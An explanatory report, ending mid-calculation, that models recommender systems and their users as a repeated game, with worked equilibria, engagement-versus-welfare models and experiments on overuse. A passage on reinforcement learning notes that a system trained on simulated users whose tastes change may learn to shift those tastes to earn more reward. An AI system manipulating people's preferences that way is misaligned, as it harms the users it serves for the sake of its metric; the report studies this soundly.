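# Recommender systems and their users as players in a repeated game: models, equilibria and the difference from maximising engagement

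## The feedback between users and recommender systems, and the game theory needed to model it

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses what each user of an online service sees or hears next, such as the videos in a TikTok feed, the songs in a Spotify playlist or the films on a Netflix home page. The service records each play, skip and like, and engineers train the next version of the algorithm on these records. Users then respond to the new version's recommendations, which produces more records for training. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a paper on a field experiment, describes this loop. One short-video platform has more than 400 million daily users and generates more than 50 billion interaction records a day, according to *UniFormer* (2026), which presents a new ranking model.

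Because users and recommender systems adapt to each other, some researchers in computer science and economics model their interaction as a repeated game between the user and the platform (the recommender system treated as a player with a goal). They study which strategies the two players settle on, and how the outcome differs from the feed that would get the most engagement (measured use, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched) from a user who never adapted.

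In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe a Spotify listener who skips a song she likes but considers a guilty pleasure, because she fears that playing it would fill her later recommendations with similar songs. Her fear has some basis. On a help page updated in March 2026, Spotify lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape a user's "taste profile", and explains that listening to an artist may bring more songs by that artist. Her skip therefore counts against a song she enjoys. Spotify offers a setting that reduces a track's influence on the profile, but a listener has to know about it and make the effort to use it.

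### How a recommender system learns from behaviour

Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes a process that is much the same on most large platforms. When a user opens the app, a fast first pass cuts the catalogue down to a few hundred candidates. A trained model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, based on how similar users responded to similar items. The platform sorts the candidates by that estimate, makes some adjustments, such as adding variety, and shows the top of the list. It then uses what the user does next as training data.

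The estimate usually covers several kinds of behaviour. X released the code for its feed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the ranking model predicts 15 actions, including likes, replies, dwell time, blocks and reports, and that a weighted formula combines the predictions into one score.

Platforms rely on such signals because every video they show produces a reaction they can count. A company may care about revenue or about whether its users are content, but an algorithm cannot use either goal alone to choose which of two videos to show next. Reactions also accumulate quickly. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of the videos leaves records on more than half a million.

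In *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), each training record contains the user, the video, the context in which it appeared, the video's length, and the time the user spent watching, but no separate entry for the algorithm that picked the video. The model learns to predict watch time from the other four items.

Leaving this feedback out of a model is harmless only if a user's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. This may be called the fixed-behaviour assumption. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) uses the economists' term, exogeneity, and gives the example of a skipped YouTube video. YouTube can treat the skip as a judgement on the video only if the user would have skipped it whichever algorithm had offered it. Formally, the probability of behaviour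 *b* in response to item *z* must be the same under every algorithm.

The assumption seems to work well enough for platforms when they make small adjustments. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a live short-video service whose engineers began to give more weight to likes that come late in a video, which they took as a sign of lasting appreciation, and less to early likes, which they took to be indiscriminate. Watch time rose by 0.13% and the interaction rate by 3.5%. These gains don't show whether users would keep timing their likes the same way if they learned of the rule. The 2023 paper by Cen and colleagues describes how such a change could go wrong. A platform that no longer trusts likes starts to measure how fast people scroll, but users find out and begin to scroll with their future feed in mind, so the platform can't trust the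 new signal either.

### Two ways in which the assumption fails

Users may deliberately change their behaviour while their tastes stay the same. The listener with her guilty pleasure does this, and nearly half of the participants whom Cen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 reported something similar. Users' tastes can also change unintentionally because of what they have seen, which is called preference drift. Kulkarni's *The Human-Machine Game*, an informal essay that already calls the whole loop a game, gives the example of a viewer who learns about umami from a Netflix cooking show and afterwards enjoys savoury food more.

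Deliberate skips and preference drift require different changes to the model. A deliberate skip misrepresents a taste the user does have, and a platform that understood the user's reasons could in principle infer that taste. When preferences drift, the record may be accurate on each date and still mislead, because the feed partly shapes the user's taste and there is no fixed taste to recover. Modelling deliberate skips requires a user with aims and with beliefs about the algorithm, while modelling drift requires a rule for how tastes change.

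In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual ways of building AI systems supply neither. One common design represents every user and every item by a list of numbers and recommends the items whose numbers best match the user's. It assumes that both lists are fixed and only need to be measured. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a long-run reward, often relies on simulated users whose reactions are much simpler than those of real users. If the simulated users' tastes can change, the system may learn to shift them to earn more reward.

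Dean and her co-authors think designers need "formal interaction models", which describe mathematically how a system and its users change each other. In general, each party has an internal state, a rule for how that state changes, and a rule for how it produces visible output. Each party's output is the other's input. In their example, which models boredom, *x* is a user's attention span and *y* is the quality of the video on the screen. The user watches for *x* times *y* minutes, and the attention span for the next video is 0.5*x* + *y*, so attention fades by half each time and good videos restore it.

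If the platform always shows videos of quality 1, attention settles at 2 (half of 2, plus 1, is 2 again) and the user watches each video for 2 minutes. Suppose the platform considers switching to videos of quality 0.5. If its engineers assume that the behaviour they have measured is fixed, they will forecast 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute per video. That is correct for the first video, but attention then drops to 1.5, to 1.25, and on towards 1, so watch time falls towards half a minute, which is half the forecast.

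Dean and colleagues see four uses for such models: building realistic simulators, measuring how strongly systems and users affect one another in practice, foreseeing harm to society, and finding ways to prevent it. They say no single model suits all four. A simulator must specify every reaction, measurement requires observable quantities, and foreseeing harm works best with a model simple enough to show what drives the result. They say research on recommender systems has concentrated on foreseeing and preventing harm and has given little attention to simulation and measurement. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites one in which Leqi and co-authors tested the assumption that an item's appeal to a user stays constant and found that it did not hold.

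### The basic terms of game theory

Dean and her co-authors leave the choice of mathematics open. Game theory suits cases where users act with a purpose, and it needs only a few terms.

A player is a party whose choices affect the outcome and who prefers some outcomes to others. In a video feed, the players are the platform and the user. A strategy is a complete rule for acting, such as "like only what I want more of" for the user, or "show the video with the highest expected watch time" for the platform. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player has done. The platform's payoff might be minutes watched, and the user's is whatever the video was worth to her. In each round of the 2023 model of Cen and colleagues, the platform offers an item *z* and the user responds with a behaviour *b*. The platform then receives a payoff *V*(*z*, *b*) and the user receives *U*(*z*, *b*), and these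 payoffs need not rise and fall together.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the platform counts only completed videos, the best response of a user who wants fewer prank videos is to leave them before the end. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. For example, a feed may hold only short clips because the user opens nothing else, while she opens only clips because the feed holds nothing else. If she alone stopped opening clips, she would have nothing to watch, and if the platform alone switched to documentaries, it would lose her clicks. This would be an equilibrium even if both would be better off with documentaries.

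In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, choosing it in anticipation of the follower's best response. For example, a platform leads if it announces that only watch time counts and keeps to that rule, and a user follows by letting good videos run and closing bad ones immediately.

A repeated game is the same game played over several rounds, so players can react to what happened earlier. If a user skips prank videos today, for example, the recommender can show fewer of them tomorrow. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rounds count. A payoff *t* rounds ahead is multiplied by δ*ᵗ*, so with δ = 0.9 a good video three rounds from now is worth about 73% of the same video now.

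These terms can be used to calculate when a user should skip a song or video. Suppose watching a prank video is worth 2 to her and skipping it is worth 0. If she watches, pranks dominate her feed and every later round is worth 0.5 to her. If she skips, the feed stays mixed and every later round is worth 1. By skipping, she loses 2 now and gains 0.5 in each later round, which adds up to 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ), where δ is her discount factor. Skipping is therefore better when δ is above 0.8. A naive user watches the video because she takes the best immediate action and ignores its effect on later recommendations. A strategic user considers that effect and skips the video if she is patient enough.

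Cen and colleagues (2023) leave out discounting and assume that users care about their long-run payoff. They argue that people think about how a platform will use their data but hardly about when. If users discounted future payoffs, a platform could discourage strategic behaviour simply by waiting before it learned from new data. In their model, that delay would have little effect.

### Equilibria and fixed points

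Writers on this subject sometimes call fixed points equilibria. A fixed point is a state of the algorithm and the user that the process leaves unchanged once it is reached. The attention span of 2 in the boredom example is a fixed point, and no one chose it. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is defined by incentives, since it requires that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

A recommender system can reach a fixed point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose a user would watch a cooking video for 3 minutes and a news video for 5, but the platform initially estimates 3 and 2. It shows her only cooking videos, she watches each for 3 minutes, and retraining leaves the estimates unchanged. This can continue forever because the process never tries news, even though switching to news would gain the platform 2 minutes per video if the user kept the same strategy. By contrast, if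 all players keep moving to their best responses, play can settle only where no player would gain by changing strategy alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Dean and colleagues rely on a similar link when they equate the equilibria of games among content creators with fixed points of the underlying process.

The distinction has been worked out most fully for predictions that alter what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. A model is optimal if it performs best when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. They find conditions under which stable and optimal models are close, but in general the two differ, and *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) states that stable solutions can be "drastically suboptimal". *Optimizing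 the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) treats the situation as a game between the decision-maker and the population. In that game, the optimal model is the choice of a Stackelberg leader, who anticipates the population's response, whereas retraining only reacts to the last response.

However, researchers use the word "equilibrium" loosely. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), for example, introduces stability as an "equilibrium notion". When the word appears in this literature, it is worth checking whether anyone in the model could gain by acting differently.

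### The order of the modelling decisions

The modeller must first specify the players' payoffs, because every later result depends on them. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) reports on a review of documents about five large platforms and concludes that the goals their designers choose largely determine what users see. YouTube, for example, aims to maximise watch time and tends to recommend less intense material, because people end intense experiences sooner. The modeller must also decide what the user wants, which may be quite different from a long session.

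Models also differ in who moves first. In the 2023 model of Cen and colleagues, the platform declares its algorithm and the user adapts to it with full knowledge, which the authors admit is a strong assumption. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), users first commit to a way of engaging, and the algorithm responds. Both orders are defensible, and they may lead to different outcomes.

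If the players do not know each other's strategies from the start, the model needs rules for how they learn. In the 2023 paper, the platform has a finite list of possible user types and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which type the user is as it observes her behaviour. If she matches no type on the list, the platform can settle on false beliefs about her. A modeller who thinks that users' tastes change must also add a rule for how they change and specify whether the platform gains from changing them.

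Further players are worth adding only after that. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) criticise most recommender systems in use for optimising short-sightedly for one user at a time, even though the content available to recommend depends on creators, who have their own costs and incentives.

The finished model has to be tested against users' actual behaviour. This is difficult because a like may express enjoyment or a wish to steer the feed, and the platform sees the same like in both cases. For their 2024 experiment, Cen and colleagues built their own music player so that they could change what people believed about the algorithm while controlling the songs. Redesign comes last, because a change that works on naive users may fail once they see through it. The 2023 paper proposes an algorithm that gives users no reason to strategise and guarantees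 them a minimum payoff.

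## Setting the payoffs: why time spent is not the same as what users want

The simplest way to set the payoffs in a model of a feed is to use minutes watched for both the platform and the user. This assumes that people watch what they like, so a user who stays longer gets more from the service. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. If it held for feeds, the platform and the user would want the same thing, and there would be little conflict between them to model.

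In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party guest to show how inferring what people want from how much they consume can fail. The guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. A considerate host sees that the chips are almost gone and refills the bowl. The guest was hoping the bowl would be taken away, but eats the new chips too. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. The host can't tell from how much the guest eats whether the guest wants a refill.

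### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, so the user's payoff counts only what system 2 gets. This is a value judgement, and the mathematics does not depend on it being right. Someone who thinks a mindless half-hour has some worth of its own would add a term for it, which would bring engagement and utility closer together.

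Four numbers describe the feed and the user's situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have got elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. They call this moreishness, as with food that leaves people wanting one more bite.

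If an item appeals to system 1, the next one starts before the user has thought about leaving. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. While system 2 favours continuing, the user carries on whichever system is in control. Once system 2 favours stopping, the user can leave only after an item that does not appeal to system 1.

A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part contains one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, and 1 + *q* + *q*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *q*). Each of these items is worth *v* − *W* on balance. The unwanted part begins only if the last wanted item appealed to system 1, so it has at least one item with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and on average *p*/(1 − *p*). System 2 gets nothing from these items and loses *W* on each. Over the whole session:

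expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Before a visit, system 2 estimates the expected utility and stays away if it is negative. Length and utility are then both zero.

With *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, the wanted part lasts 10 items on average, and raising *p* has these effects:

| *p* | Unwanted items | Session length | User utility |
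|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

As *p* goes from 0 to 0.9, sessions nearly double in length while the user loses nine tenths of her utility. She quits once *p* is just past 10/11. An engineer watching session lengths would see them improve steadily and then collapse without warning.

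Suppose the engineers measure behaviour at *p* = 0.9 and assume that users will keep visiting. They will forecast 29 items per session at *p* = 0.95 and more at every higher *p*, so the short-run engagement maximum is the most moreish feed they can build, but nobody would open that feed. The long-run engagement maximum allows for users leaving and is at *p* = 10/11, with 20 items per session. A platform that found this point by experiment would keep its users, but they would gain nothing from the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever *p* is the only thing the platform can change. While a user's utility is above zero, making the feed slightly more moreish lengthens her sessions without driving her away, so engagement peaks only when her utility reaches zero.

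### Why a platform that wants to help can still go wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to give users as much utility as possible, and that it can observe session lengths but not utility. If *p* were 0, a user's utility would be (*v* − *W*) times the length of her session, so longer sessions from the same kind of content would mean higher utility. The platform interprets session lengths this way without knowing that system 1 also affects them. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would make the same mistake if the plug-in could see only users' activity.

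Collecting more session data would not help, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1. A feed with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 produces sessions of 14 items on average and a utility of 16. Swapping the two values keeps the average at 14 items but lowers the utility to 1. Replacing a profit-seeking platform with a benevolent one therefore changes nothing in the model unless the benevolent one also observes something besides session length.

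A company that tracked only the length of visits would miss the people who stopped visiting. People differ in what else they could be doing, so *W* differs between them. In the example with *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, everyone whose *W* is below about 1.82 visits when *p* is 0.5, but only those with *W* below about 1.05 visit when *p* rises to 0.9. The average session among the remaining users grows from 11 items to 19, while the people with better alternatives no longer appear in the data.

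Surveys after a session also help, though they are expected to yield far less data than clicks do. Kleinberg and colleagues, who make that prediction, show that satisfaction eventually rises with session length if *q* is greater than *p*, and eventually falls if *p* is greater. An unusually long session is probably due to whichever system is more persistent. If a platform found that satisfaction rose with length at first and then fell, it could conclude that its content was valuable but too moreish.

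The model leaves a good deal out. The user can choose whether to visit, but she can't train the feed, which a later model of users with inconsistent preferences allows. The content also doesn't adapt during a session, and the user's habits never change.

### What the platform can choose: the content manifold

Platforms set *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly. Their engineers choose features such as topic, video length or editing style, and these choices determine the combination of the three values. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach the "content manifold". Whether more engagement is good for users depends on the direction in which the platform can move along this manifold.

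Suppose again that the platform starts with *p* = 0, *q* = 0.9, *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, which gives sessions of 10 items and a utility of 10. The platform then doubles the length of sessions. If it does this with better material, raising *q* to 0.95 and *v* to 2.05, utility rises to 21. If it instead raises *p* to 10/11, utility falls to 0. It might also stretch out what people came for, for example by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.2, sessions again last 20 items but utility falls to 4, even though system 1 plays no part.

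Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most engagement is worse for users than the best available feed, it must either have higher moreishness, or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

A platform can seldom change one number alone. Funny videos may be both more moreish and more valuable, so suppose that *v* = 2 + 0.4*p*, with *q* still at 0.9. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 increases the user's utility from 10 to 11 and lengthens her sessions from 10 items to 11. Raising *p* further keeps lengthening her sessions but lowers her utility, which reaches zero at a *p* of about 0.93, when sessions last about 24 items. Because sessions lengthen throughout, the platform can't tell from engagement figures alone when the change starts to harm her.

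Similarly, showing more thumbnails gives system 2 a better choice but also makes it more likely that one of them will catch system 1. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement tended to peak with more options than were best for users. They also found a case where the opposite was true, because a wider choice had made users pickier about staying.

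Engagement is a good guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If *p* never exceeds 0.1, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for users has sessions of 10 items, then by the paper's formula maximising engagement lowers users' utility by at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. A library of language lessons might meet these conditions, while a feed that draws on everything people upload probably doesn't, but this depends on the content and can't be determined from the theory.

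### Experiments on overuse

In 2020 the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much social media use people would rather do without (*Digital addiction*, 2026). They recruited around 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers let one randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app, which blocked the app once the time was up. Although there was no reward for using the limits, 89% of the group used them, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if their use always matched their wishes.

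Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

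In the running example, if *p* were about 0.82, 31% of a session would be unwanted and the user would lose 4.5 of a possible 10 units of utility. This translation is rough because the economists' model includes habits and the two-system model doesn't, but it shows that people can overuse a service this much and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues also estimate that overuse causes a welfare loss of about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that individual platforms benefit their users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

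The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the effect larger. Estimated overuse rose when they reweighted the sample to resemble the US population. The study didn't vary the ranking algorithm, so it measures the gap between how much people use and how much they want to use on reflection, but not how much of that gap the algorithm causes.

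*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original paper on the experiment, reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This is awkward for the two-system model, where the platform stops raising *p* because the user correctly forecasts what a visit will be worth to her. Suppose she believes that *p* is 0.9 when it is really 0.95. She keeps opening the app because she expects a utility of 1, but she gets −9. The platform records sessions of 29 items and no departures. She might learn from repeated bad visits, but until she does, engagement can rise past the point where the service is worthless to her.

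Even people with perfect self-control can end up using a service they would rather be without. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university. They said they would do this if two thirds of its students signed up. On average, users were willing to pay $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. By this measure, 60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users would be better off if the service did not exist. These figures come from a June 2024 draft, and the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 keeps the conclusion.

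The two TikTok averages differ by $79, which the researchers interpret as the average user's loss from being without TikTok while others still have it. Fear of missing out was the reason users gave most often for staying. In the two-system model, *W* falls when a user's friends are all on the app. Visits are then weaker evidence of utility than they seem, since people keep coming partly because the alternative has got worse. The same method gave a large positive value for map apps, so a general distaste for technology doesn't explain the result. However, the students had to imagine a collective deactivation that might never happen, and those asked about Instagram put its likelihood at about 45% on average. Students who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less.

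### Audits of ranked feeds

To find out whether the ranking itself departs from what users want, researchers have to compare it with another ranking of similar content. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

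Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread). But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one.

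The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking serves people badly for all content. It failed on political content, which fits the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that content varies and that, for some of it, higher engagement goes with greater value to the user. All these effects are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied broader values such as tradition, caring and security. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.302, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between users' values and those the algorithm pushed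 up the feed was −0.150. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

They explain this by what the platform's payoff counts. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative, presumably because people reply in order to argue. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm responds to an angry reply by showing similar posts, the user has more to be angry about and replies again. Epstein and colleagues say that this account still needs a causal test, and the part on individual behaviour rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Still, it is a good reason not to model engagement as a single quantity. A platform could change its payoff just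 by changing the weights, and the new payoff might be closer to the user's or further from it.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what users want, the obvious alternative is to ask them. Milli and colleagues tried this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten rated highest. The resulting list contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based one.

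Later studies have built whole feeds in this way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds based on interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. The method of asking evidently matters, because when other participants set out their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the result and 28% the baseline, which was no clear improvement.

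People in such tests might judge a feed differently after using it for months. Some evidence comes from live services, though without published numbers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. The experts also agreed that many platforms already do this to some extent, although engagement still dominates.

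Economists have long distrusted what people say they want, because it may not predict what they do and because people tend to give the answer they think the researcher wants. A user may ask for documentaries out of vanity and then find them boring. Even carefully considered stated preferences can have bad effects. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the list based on people's answers was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side. The tweets it showed were less hostile to the user's own side but about as hostile to her opponents. The news study found no such narrowing, and its participants said they wanted politically diverse views, so the effect may depend on the material. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from opponents, and that the twenty or so tweets in the audit may have included few of them.

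This objection is weaker against the experiments with money and time limits. Participants who locked their own apps, or paid to keep the lock, gave up access or money to act on a considered preference. Their behaviour also reveals a preference, but one that system 2 expressed in advance, while system 1 was not yet in control. A time limit shows how long someone wants to watch but not which videos she would choose, so it is a much coarser signal than a survey. A modeller who wants to assign user payoffs to individual items still has to rely on ratings, but can check the total against the limits people set for themselves.

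## Choosing the order of moves and solving the game: a worked example

When the platform and the user have separate payoffs, the outcome also depends on who moves first and what each can commit to. The small game below shows how much this matters. The game and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Each week the platform sets *x*, the share of tempting items in the feed, between 0 and 1. Tempting items keep the user watching but make a visit worth less to her. The user chooses *n*, her number of visits that week, which can be a fraction if it is read as an average over several weeks. A visit lasts 2 + 10*x* minutes and has a value to her of *v* = 3 − 4*x*. The platform's payoff is her total minutes, *n*(2 + 10*x*). Her own payoff, or surplus, is

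*n* × *v* − *n*²/8

The second term is the value of what she gives up by visiting. It grows faster than *n* because each further visit displaces something more important. One more visit adds *v* and takes away about *n*/4, so she does best when *n*/4 = *v*, or *n* = 4*v*. Her surplus is then 4*v*² − 2*v*² = 2*v*². If *v* is zero or negative, she stays away.

### The forecast from fixed behaviour

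Suppose the feed starts with no tempting items. Each visit is worth 3, so she makes 12 visits of 2 minutes. The platform gets 24 minutes and she gets a surplus of 18.

Engineers who make the fixed-behaviour assumption expect 12 visits whatever the feed contains, so they forecast 12(2 + 10*x*) minutes. This forecast rises to 144 minutes at *x* = 1, the short-run engagement maximum. But at *x* = 1 a visit is worth −1 to the user, so once she has adapted she makes no visits and the platform gets 0 minutes.

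| *x* | Minutes forecast from 12 visits | Visits after she adapts | Minutes obtained | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 10.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 8.8 | 35.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.275 | 57 | 7.6 | 36.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 72 | 5.6 | 33.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 4 | 28 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 144 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For small changes, the forecast is too high but has the right sign. If a platform raised *x* a little at a time, its minutes would grow until *x* reached 0.275, while the user's surplus would fall at every step.

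### When neither player sees the other's choice

Now suppose the platform and the user choose simultaneously, and only once. If the user visits at all, the platform's best response is *x* = 1, because that makes each visit longest. Her best response to *x* = 1 is to stay away. So no Nash equilibrium has a positive number of visits.

The equilibria that remain have *n* = 0 and *x* of at least 0.75. She has no reason to visit such a feed, and the platform gains nothing by improving it while she stays away. Both get 0, although *x* = 0 with 12 visits would give them 24 and 18. The platform cannot reach that outcome by promising a clean feed, since it would want to break the promise as soon as she had decided to visit.

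### When the platform commits first

If the platform can fix *x* where the user can see it, and cannot change it afterwards, it can work out her reply in advance. Its total minutes are

4(3 − 4*x*)(2 + 10*x*) = 24 + 88*x* − 160*x*²

The slope of this curve is 88 − 320*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0.275. A visit then lasts 4.75 minutes and is worth 1.9 to her, so she makes 7.6 visits. The platform gets 36.1 minutes and she gets a surplus of 7.22. This outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the platform as leader, and also the long-run engagement maximum.

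In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, maximising long-run engagement could leave the user with no benefit, because she either kept visiting or quit. In this example, she gradually visits less as the feed gets worse, so the platform starts to lose minutes while she still benefits from visiting.

The platform benefits from committing to its choice of *x*. Once the user has settled on 7.6 visits, switching to *x* = 1 would bring 91.2 minutes that week instead of 36.1, but a user who foresaw the switch would not come. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such commitments in the 1950s. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize, retells his example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat. The tactic works only if the commitment is irreversible or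 very costly to undo. An announced ranking rule doesn't meet that condition if engineers can quietly change it at any time.

### When the user commits first

Whether the user does better as the leader depends on what she can commit to. Suppose she commits to a number of visits, such as opening the app 12 times a week. Since the number won't change, the platform sets *x* = 1. She then loses 1 on each visit, in addition to the time it takes. The same happens with any positive number, so the best number she can commit to is 0.

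Suppose instead that she commits to making 12 visits if *x* = 0 and none otherwise. The platform can now have either 24 minutes or nothing, so it chooses *x* = 0. Her surplus is 18, the highest the game allows. The rule works because it makes her visits depend on what the platform does. In Schelling's analysis of deterrence, a country can keep the peace in the same way, by committing to mobilise its army if and only if its rival does.

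A less strict rule would also work. The platform prefers *x* = 0 as long as every other feed brings it fewer than 24 minutes, so she could still make just under 8 visits of 3 minutes each at *x* = 0.1. But if the platform sets *x* to 0.1 anyway, following any such rule is against her interest. Her best choice is then 10.4 visits, with a surplus of 13.5, whereas following the strict rule gives her a surplus of zero. If the platform expects her to give in, it will ignore the rule.

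Game theorists exclude empty threats of this kind by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. If the platform moves first and the user cannot commit in advance, the only such equilibrium has *x* = 0.275.

Who leads in practice may depend on how often each side adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who adapt to an algorithm that classifies them, as loan applicants adapt to a credit score. If the algorithm updates much more often than the people do, it reaches its best response before they next adapt, so in effect they move first. The paper gives the example of ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and log back on. It also finds that, in one standard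 type of classifier, both sides do better when the people lead.

That result doesn't carry over to this game. If the platform retrains every hour and the user rethinks her habits once a month, she is the leader, but she has committed only to a number of visits. The platform will then raise *x* to 1, and if she foresees this she will stay away. The report later covers how the two sides learn to play when neither knows the other's payoffs.

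### Playing every week

Repetition can make up for the platform's inability to commit. Suppose the platform and the user play every week. The user decides how often to open the app before she knows that week's feed, but learns *x* by the end of the week. She expects an agreed *x* and chooses the number of visits that is best for her at that *x*. If the platform ever sets a different *x*, she quits for good.

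Take *x* = 0.275. Keeping to it brings the platform 36.1 minutes every week, which is worth 36.1/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is its discount factor. The most it can get from a breach is 91.2 minutes once, by setting *x* = 1, and nothing afterwards. It keeps to the agreed feed if

36.1/(1 − δ) ≥ 91.2

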